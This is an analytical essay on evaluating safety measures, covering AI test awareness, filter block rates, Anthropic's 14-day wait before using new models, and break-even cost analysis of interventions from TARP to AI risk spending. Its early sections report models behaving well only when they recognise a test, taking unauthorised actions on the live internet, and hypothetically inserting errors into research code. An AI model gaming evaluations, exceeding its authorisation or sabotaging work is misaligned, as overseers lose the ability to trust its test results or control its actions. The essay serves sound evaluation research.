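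Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, gave a more general assessment in his *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this seven months after his colleagues published their encouraging results, so it is best to treat the advice data as a promising exception until other laboratories reproduce it.

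The effect of a safeguard can also depend on a model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. An evaluator should therefore repeat the with-and-without test on each new model instead of assuming that an old result still holds.

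She should also withhold some tests from the developer. Once a developer trains on a test, or on close copies of it, a better score no longer shows whether the problem is gone or still occurs in cases the test doesn't cover. Kutasov's team consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. When Anthropic first ran its misalignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model appeared to misbehave 0% of the time. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this was because the model had become very good at recognising tests.

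Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have scored well because it was trained on similar cases or because it could spot tests. These explanations may be connected, because training on thousands of invented dilemmas also gives a model practice at recognising them.

Test scores can be very misleading if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of all tests, it misbehaves in 5% of them. If further training, intended as a safeguard, teaches it to recognise 95% of tests and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 0.5%. The safeguard seems to have cut misbehaviour by 90%, but users are no safer.

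A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic found the model tended to keep believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was not. A model with that belief may do things in a test that it would refuse to do elsewhere, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. But it may also do them outside tests if it makes the same mistake there.

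Researchers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so it could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can instead find internal signals associated with recognising a test, suppress them and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more, the original score made it look safer than it was.

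Comparing test results with a sample of real use also helps. If a safeguard halves misbehaviour in both, the model's awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the result.

### From blocked requests to harm prevented

Even a perfectly realistic test covers only part of the path to a disaster. Suppose a developer finds that its filter blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon. To estimate the harm that remains, an evaluator has to multiply four numbers:

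harm per year = attempts × share not blocked × share of those that gain real help × chance that help leads to harm

With 1,000 attempts a year, 1% not blocked, real help in 20% of the remaining cases and a 1 in 1,000 chance that help leads to serious harm, the answer is 0.002, or one disaster every 500 years. Without the filter it would be 0.2, or one every five years. All these figures are invented, and an evaluator would know some of the real ones far better than others:

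| Link | Best guess | Plausible range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 4 |
| Share not blocked | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 4 |
| Share of those that gain real help | 20% | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Chance that help leads to harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 |

If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the top of the range for yearly harm is about 180 times the bottom. Learning the exact share that the filter blocks would reduce that ratio only to about 150, while learning the exact chance that help leads to harm would reduce it to about 11. That chance is therefore the largest source of uncertainty, and it is also the hardest to test, because nobody can run a trial in which people try to cause a disaster.

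Experts disagree about how likely an AI's help is to lead to harm. Many are reassured that most people have never worked in a laboratory. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this is weak protection, because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the chance of harm is nearer the top of its range.

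A filter that blocks 99% of attempts prevents 99% of the harm only if it leaves the other three numbers unchanged and nobody would have caused harm without the model. Each row below drops one of these assumptions.

| What is different | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% |
| Half of the people blocked get the same help from another model | about 50% |
| Experts make 20 of the 1,000 attempts and cause nearly all the harm, and the filter stops only 10 of them | about 50% |
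| People succeed 1.4 times as often with the model as without it | about 28% |

In the third row, the filter still blocks 99% of attempts because it stops all 980 by other people, but the attempts it misses are the ones that matter most. An average block rate doesn't show this, so testers should report separately how well the filter works against skilled and determined people.

The last row uses the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial. If people succeed 1.4 times as often with AI, then 10 of every 14 successes would have happened without it, and even a perfect filter could prevent only the other four. At the ratio of 4.16 from the computer-based tasks, a filter that blocks 99% would prevent about 75% of the harm. Neither trial studied people who wanted to do harm, so these figures show how much the answer depends on uplift but don't establish the true answer.

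The block rate can also be misleading if it counts requests instead of people. If each request has an independent 99% chance of being blocked, about 40% of people who make 50 requests will get at least one answer.

### What to write down beforehand

Much of this evidence is useful only if somebody records it before the result is known. The laboratory trial is a good model. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants started work, and a companion study asked specialists and experienced forecasters to predict the success rate in each group.

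| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

These are conditional forecasts, one for each version of events, so we can see what the forecasters got wrong. They overestimated how many people would finish, since a rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes with AI instead of 4. But their ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's margin of error, so the trial doesn't refute their view that AI would help. We would have learned much less if they had predicted only that "AI will increase the risk".

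Because the researchers assigned people at random, the difference between the two forecasts was a prediction of AI's effect alone. With most decisions about safeguards, a company is more likely to act when it is worried, so the difference would also reflect the risk that worried it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss will decide whether the company acts.

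Companies sometimes make good predictions of a narrower kind. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find weaknesses in its filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the deadline of 1 January 2027, the comparison that would determine success, and the company's "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. On 6 October, Anthropic declared that it had met the goal. Outsiders can use such a record to hold the company to its goal. The record shows that the company built the tool, but not how much harm the tool will prevent. To show that, Anthropic would also have had to predict how many weaknesses would remain open with and without the system.

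The evaluator should define in advance what counts as a near miss, and record the hours of use along with the incidents. She should also look for a comparison group that doesn't have the safeguard. Withholding a proven safeguard would be wrong, but when a developer can't give a new one to everybody at once, those who have to wait can be that group.

### Fourteen days at Anthropic

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits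 Times, 2026) reports that it could grow longer over time.

The passage is clear about what Anthropic will do, but it gives no outcome to measure or result that would count as failure. Outsiders have made some predictions. Lifland forecasts a delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all office work, assuming Anthropic keeps up the wait as AI takes over more of the research. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

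These are conditional forecasts too, but nobody will be able to check them directly. The arrival dates of these milestones are uncertain by far more than a few weeks, so the actual dates will not show whether the wait delayed them. The longer delays also depend on the rule covering every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The law Amodei proposes would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities.

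In a rougher estimate, Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it, so six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days at most. That treats each wait as a complete stop. The formula for Anthropic's pretraining delay gives a smaller figure because staff can keep using the previous model. If each new model made research 50% faster, a 14-day wait would delay progress by about 4.7 days, and six waits would delay it by about 28 days.

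A 14-day wait is a small gain over no wait at all, but Häggström's main complaint is that the proper comparison is with Anthropic abandoning the attempt to build such dangerous systems. That is a fair objection to the policy. To measure what the wait achieves, though, Anthropic should still compare it with the same company without the rule.

Anthropic could use its own past to estimate that alternative. If its researchers usually needed ten days to start using a new model anyway, the rule would add only four. So the company should record how quickly they put earlier models to work, before people's memories fade or their habits change. It should also log what they use each new model for during the wait, because capabilities research is easily confused with other research.

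The most useful near miss would be a serious fault that testers find during the wait. Suppose they discover on the ninth day that a model quietly inserts errors into research code. Without the rule, the model might already have been helping to build its successor. To judge how much the wait contributed, Anthropic would need a record of which tests it had planned to finish before giving researchers the model and which it ran only because of the extra time.

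Anthropic would break its promise if it let some teams skip the wait, but it could make some teams wait longer. It could randomly assign half of its research teams to start using the new model on day 15 and the other half on day 29. The difference in their progress during those two weeks would show how much the model speeds up research, which matters most to estimates of the delay. Because teams share code and results, the late teams would get some of the benefit early, so the comparison would probably understate the speed-up.

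Finally, Anthropic should decide how many models it will observe before judging the rule. If testers find no serious fault during the first four waits, that won't show that waiting is pointless, because the result would still be compatible with a chance of about 50% that testers would find one during the next wait.

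## Counting the costs and finding the break-even point

To judge an intervention, an evaluator has to compare how much it reduced the risk with how much it cost. An intervention can be right even if it saved nobody, as with the evacuation of Guadeloupe. One that averted a disaster can still be a mistake if it cost more than the reduction in risk was worth.

Let C be the cost of the intervention and L the loss if the disaster happens. With p0 and p1 again standing for the probability of disaster without and with the intervention, it pays if

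(p0 − p1) × L > C, or p0 − p1 > C / L

An intervention breaks even when it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by C/L, its yearly cost divided by the loss the disaster would cause. If a flood would do $50 million of damage and the town's flood barrier costs $800,000 a year, the barrier has to lower the yearly probability of a flood by more than 1.6 percentage points to be worth the money. It does so if the town would otherwise have done nothing, because it lowers the probability from 4% to 1%. If the town would otherwise have put out sandbags at little cost, the barrier lowers the probability only from 2% to 1% and isn't worth the money, even if it one day holds back a flood.

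The evaluator only needs to know whether the difference between the two probabilities is likely to exceed the threshold, not the exact value of either. This makes the method useful to American regulators, who can often estimate what a rule will cost but not what its benefits are worth. NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, defines break-even analysis as estimating the smallest value of the unmeasured benefits that would cover the unmeasured costs. The White House budget office recommends the method in its guidance to agencies.

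### How many attacks would justify the spending?

By 2009, American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart wrote in Slate. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they calculated how many attacks this extra spending would have to prevent to justify its cost. For attacks like the car bomb that failed to go off in Times Square in 2010, it would have to prevent 1,667 a year, or more than four a day.

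In Nieman Watchdog, they applied the same method to attacks like the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people, and put the loss from each attack at no more than $5 billion. Dividing $75 billion by $5 billion shows that the extra security would have to prevent 15 such attacks a year to break even. Their threshold is 30 attacks a year, which implies they assumed the security would stop only about half of them.

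The break-even point depends on the size of the attack. If a nuclear bomb in a city would do $5 trillion of damage, the same spending would pay for itself if it cut the yearly probability of one by 1.5 percentage points. Mueller and Stewart show that small attacks can't justify the money, but someone defending the spending can always assume a larger one.

The $75 billion also leaves out costs that don't appear in a budget. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, an article by the same two researchers, lists 2,300 deaths up to the end of 2003 that occurred because fear of flying and the nuisance of extra screening led people to drive, which is more dangerous. At $10 million per life, a value American agencies commonly use, those deaths amount to $23 billion. However, only the deaths due to screening count against the security measures, because the attacks themselves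 caused the fear.

### The bill for TARP

In the CBPP study, Blinder and Zandi put the ultimate cost of TARP at about $40 billion. In their simulation without the bank bailout, American output in 2011 is $607 billion lower than it actually was. On these figures, the bailout breaks even if it cut the probability of that loss by about 7 percentage points. Both the cost and the output figure need correcting, but the threshold looks easy to meet, since by Bernanke's count 12 of the 13 largest institutions were at risk of failure.

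The $40 billion, like the Congressional Budget Office's final total of $31 billion, covers more than banks. By the office's count, the government lost $31 billion on mortgage relief and $12 billion on the car industry, but gained $9 billion on its support for financial institutions and $3 billion on partnerships to revive securities markets. If we use the $9 billion gain as the cost of rescuing the banks, the threshold falls below zero, as though the rescue would have been worthwhile even if it had no effect.

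It is a mistake to judge a decision by a cost that nobody knew when they made it. If a government lends $100 without interest to someone who has a 20% chance of repaying nothing and will otherwise repay in full, the loan has an expected cost of $20, even though the government will probably lose nothing. The Congressional Budget Office says that TARP carried "substantial financial risk" and that its cost ended up near the low end of the range people had anticipated. In August 2010 the office still expected a cost of $66 billion. It cut the estimate to $25 billion that November and, as HousingWire reported, to $19 billion the following spring, before the figure rose to $31 billion.

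Market prices from October 2008 are a better guide to the expected cost. By Veronesi and Zingales's figures, the government overpaid by 10% to 29% on its first $125 billion of bank shares. At the same rate, the $313 billion that eventually went to financial institutions had an expected cost of $33 billion to $90 billion.

The loss figure also needs correcting, because $607 billion is the shortfall for a single year. In the same simulation, the shortfalls from 2009 to 2014 total about $2,850 billion. But the model's link between bank capital and the economy is weak, and part of the loss comes from removing the stress tests.

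| Cost | Loss | Break-even reduction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (all of TARP) | $607 billion (2011 only) | 6.6 points |
| $90 billion (high estimate of the expected cost of the bank support) | $607 billion (2011 only) | 15 points |
| $90 billion | $2,850 billion (2009–14) | 3.2 points |
| $90 billion | $1,425 billion (half the simulated loss) | 6.3 points |

According to the last row, even if the model's estimate of the loss is twice the true figure, the rescue was worth its expected cost as long as it had more than about a 6% chance of preventing that smaller loss. On these figures, TARP easily passes this test.

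Much of the $90 billion is also a transfer from taxpayers to the banks' investors. A transfer can be unfair, but its only costs to the country as a whole come from the extra taxes and any change in behaviour. The change in behaviour could cost more than the taxes.

### The cost of the next crisis

Moral hazard can make a later crisis more likely, since lenders who expect another rescue charge large banks too little for risk. An evaluator should add the expected cost of this risk to the rescue's cost. If the rescue adds half a percentage point to the yearly probability of a crisis for 20 years, and each crisis costs $2,850 billion, the expected cost is about $14 billion a year, or $285 billion in total without discounting later years. Adding this to the $90 billion raises the break-even threshold from 3.2 percentage points to about 13.

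Nobody knows whether half a point is the right figure. Blinder and Zandi accept that the rescues created moral hazard, but they call its costs "conjectural, difficult to quantify, and often distant in time", while the benefits of rescuing the economy are immediate. They think refusing a rescue on these grounds could be a catastrophic mistake.

That is persuasive for October 2008, since even the delayed cost in the example would not have made TARP a bad bet if it had a good chance of working. It is less convincing as a general rule, because their estimate of the benefits also rests on conjecture, and a cost can be large even if it is hard to measure. They concede that officials who compare a vague future cost with a vivid present danger may approve too many bailouts, and they recommend stricter rules once a crisis is over.

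They also offer some evidence that moral hazard had diminished by 2015. Between 2004 and 2007, insuring $100 of a very large bank's debt against default cost about 20 cents a year. By 2015 it cost more than 60 cents, which suggests that investors had become less confident of a rescue. But according to the same study, investors ignored or underpriced risk before the crisis, so 20 cents is a poor baseline. The cost may also have risen because the banks became riskier. Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers argued in 2016 that, judging by market prices, large banks were no safer than before the crisis, despite having more capital.

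To deal with this problem, Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu compared what large banks paid to borrow before and after Lehman's failure in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, allowing for each bank's risk of insolvency. The banks paid much more afterwards, and the researchers inferred that investors thought a rescue far less likely. This is better evidence than the raw prices, though it depends on how well they measured the risk of insolvency.

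Prices show what lenders expect, but not how rescued banks behave. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura compared banks approved for TARP capital with others that applied but did not get it. The approved banks shifted towards riskier loans and securities within the same regulatory categories, so they looked safer by regulatory measures while taking more risk. Critics of the rescue had predicted this behaviour, but officials chose which banks to approve, so selection may explain some of the difference.

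### Silicon Valley Bank

The United States faced the same choice in March 2023. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, and regulators closed it the next morning. Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer, which left about 94% of the bank's deposits uninsured. Two days later the government guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, but did not protect shareholders. The FDIC later put the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at $16.3 billion and charged it mainly to large banks.

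Rising interest rates had reduced the value of banks' assets across the country. Erica Jiang and colleagues estimated that month that if half of all uninsured depositors had withdrawn their money, almost 190 banks might have been unable to repay even their insured depositors. The estimate shows that many banks were vulnerable, but not how likely such a run was.

Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner later used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that March. Most survived, largely by borrowing. The Federal Reserve had opened a new lending programme on the day of the guarantee, so it is hard to tell whether the programme or the guarantee did more to contain the runs.

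The evidence on moral hazard is mixed. Depositors kept leaving First Republic, another bank, until it failed on 1 May, so they were not counting on a guarantee. But JPMorgan Chase took over all of First Republic's deposits, so its uninsured customers lost nothing either. After three such cases, a company with millions in one bank has less reason to check whether the bank is sound. The laws passed after 2008 did not prevent this, because officials could still use an exception for threats to the whole financial system.

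### When a pause moves the danger elsewhere

A pause by one AI developer can shift work to less careful developers, much as airport screening shifted some travellers onto the roads. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay supposed that there was about an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic built advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor did. The commenter argued from those guesses that stopping alone is a bad bet.

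The same guesses give a break-even point for a shorter pause. Suppose the pause would cut Anthropic's own risk from 20% to 15%, but there is a probability q that it hands the lead to a competitor, whose risk is 40%. The total risk is

(1 − q) × 15% + q × 40%

This is below 20% only if q is below 20%. If Anthropic's own risk were just 1% and the pause halved it, q would have to be below about 1.3%. So the safer a developer believes it is compared with its rivals, the weaker its case for pausing seems. We should be suspicious of this reasoning, because every developer can believe it is safer than its rivals. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the economist Charles Jones says each company tells itself that it may be safer than the rest and should therefore stay in the race.

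A pause can also slow rivals down. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a leader that slows may take some pressure off the others. An agreement among companies would reduce q further. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. An agreement among American companies would still leave out Chinese companies, whose models Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international deal.

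Safeguards can also shift risk by encouraging wider use. If a safeguard halves incidents per hour of use, but the developer then allows three times as many hours, incidents rise by 50%. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, and that this cancelled the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later studied seat-belt laws and found no clear sign of this response, so an evaluator should measure it instead of assuming it. She should also count the benefits of wider use, for example by giving the safeguards that Anthropic added before releasing a version of Mythos some credit for whatever good that model does.

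### The price of waiting

Delaying AI does harm if AI is as useful as its developers expect. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, people will die because of any delay.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the main example, the developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, and customers lose the equivalent of 2.1 months of AI services. The move lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller.

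We can also use the break-even formula to find how bad the catastrophe must be to justify the intervention. The loss must equal at least 2.1/0.24, or about 9 months of AI services, in the more dangerous case, and 2.1/0.11, or about 19 months, in the other. Almost anyone would consider losing control of AI worse than that. But Gan chose the probabilities as a scenario rather than estimating them from evidence.

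In his model, slowing capability research doesn't automatically reduce risk. It gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but people also spend longer using each generation of dangerous models, and every extra month adds risk.

### One per cent of the economy

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also values a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual output per person. Jones concludes that the United States should probably spend at least 1% of its output each year on reducing A.I.’s existential risk. Gilson puts that 1% at more than $310 billion.

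Suppose the country did this for ten years, at a total cost of $3.1 trillion. The loss, if AI killed all 340 million Americans, would be $3,400 trillion. The break-even point is then

3.1 / 3,400 = 0.09 percentage points

If the risk is 1%, the spending has to remove about a tenth of it, or 0.1 percentage points, to break even. Jones's main example assumes that half of the risk cannot be removed, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. On those assumptions, spending 1% of output a year for ten years would lower the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to break even.

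Yet Jones's model recommends spending much more in this example, 15.8% of output every year for a decade, to bring the risk down from 1% to 0.67%. That would cost about $136,000 per person for a benefit worth about $33,000, even at the full $10 million per life. The model seems to count spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which makes a life look ten times as valuable as it should. The same problem would affect his average over 10 million simulations, which recommends spending 8.1% of output. (A third of those simulations recommend spending nothing, because the risk is low or the spending does too little.)

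The spending could still be worthwhile if the danger is greater than 1%. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the same programme would lower the risk by about 0.17 percentage points, nearly twice the reduction needed to break even. So the case for spending depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove, and there is little evidence on either.

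### When almost anything passes

Jones counts only Americans who are alive today. If we count all 8.2 billion people and value each life the same, the $3.1 trillion programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 part in 26,000. If we add a trillion future people, the loss is so large that a reduction of about 1 part in 3 million is enough, and almost any measure would pass the test.

The most serious objection is that nobody can tell whether a measure lowers the risk by 1 part in 3 million or raises it by as much. A pause that might hand the lead to a careless rival could easily do either. If it raises the risk, preventing the pause is worth trillions of dollars by the same arithmetic. The formula also can't be used to choose between measures that all pass. Money spent on one is not available for another, so an evaluator has to compare how much risk each measure removes per dollar.

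Another objection is that the $10 million value of a life may not apply to larger risks. Economists infer it largely from the extra pay that workers demand for small risks of death, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. Someone who wants $1,000 to accept such a risk would not necessarily pay $100,000, more than a year's income, to avoid a 1% risk.

Mueller and Stewart accuse security officials of "probability neglect", focusing on the worst case and forgetting to ask how likely it is. The same can happen with AI. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), calculate that even at a 1% risk of extinction, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the risk entirely. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but no programme on offer can remove the risk entirely.

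In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to relying on future generations for a different reason. Counting future lives fully would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government cannot do. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on the interests of living people, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

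The method is easier to apply to smaller disasters. In his September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage would be $300 billion, a safeguard that costs $3 billion has to cut the probability by one percentage point to break even. Security experts could test the safeguard against copies of such agents and debate whether it achieves that reduction, but they can't usefully do this for a reduction of 1 part in 3 million.
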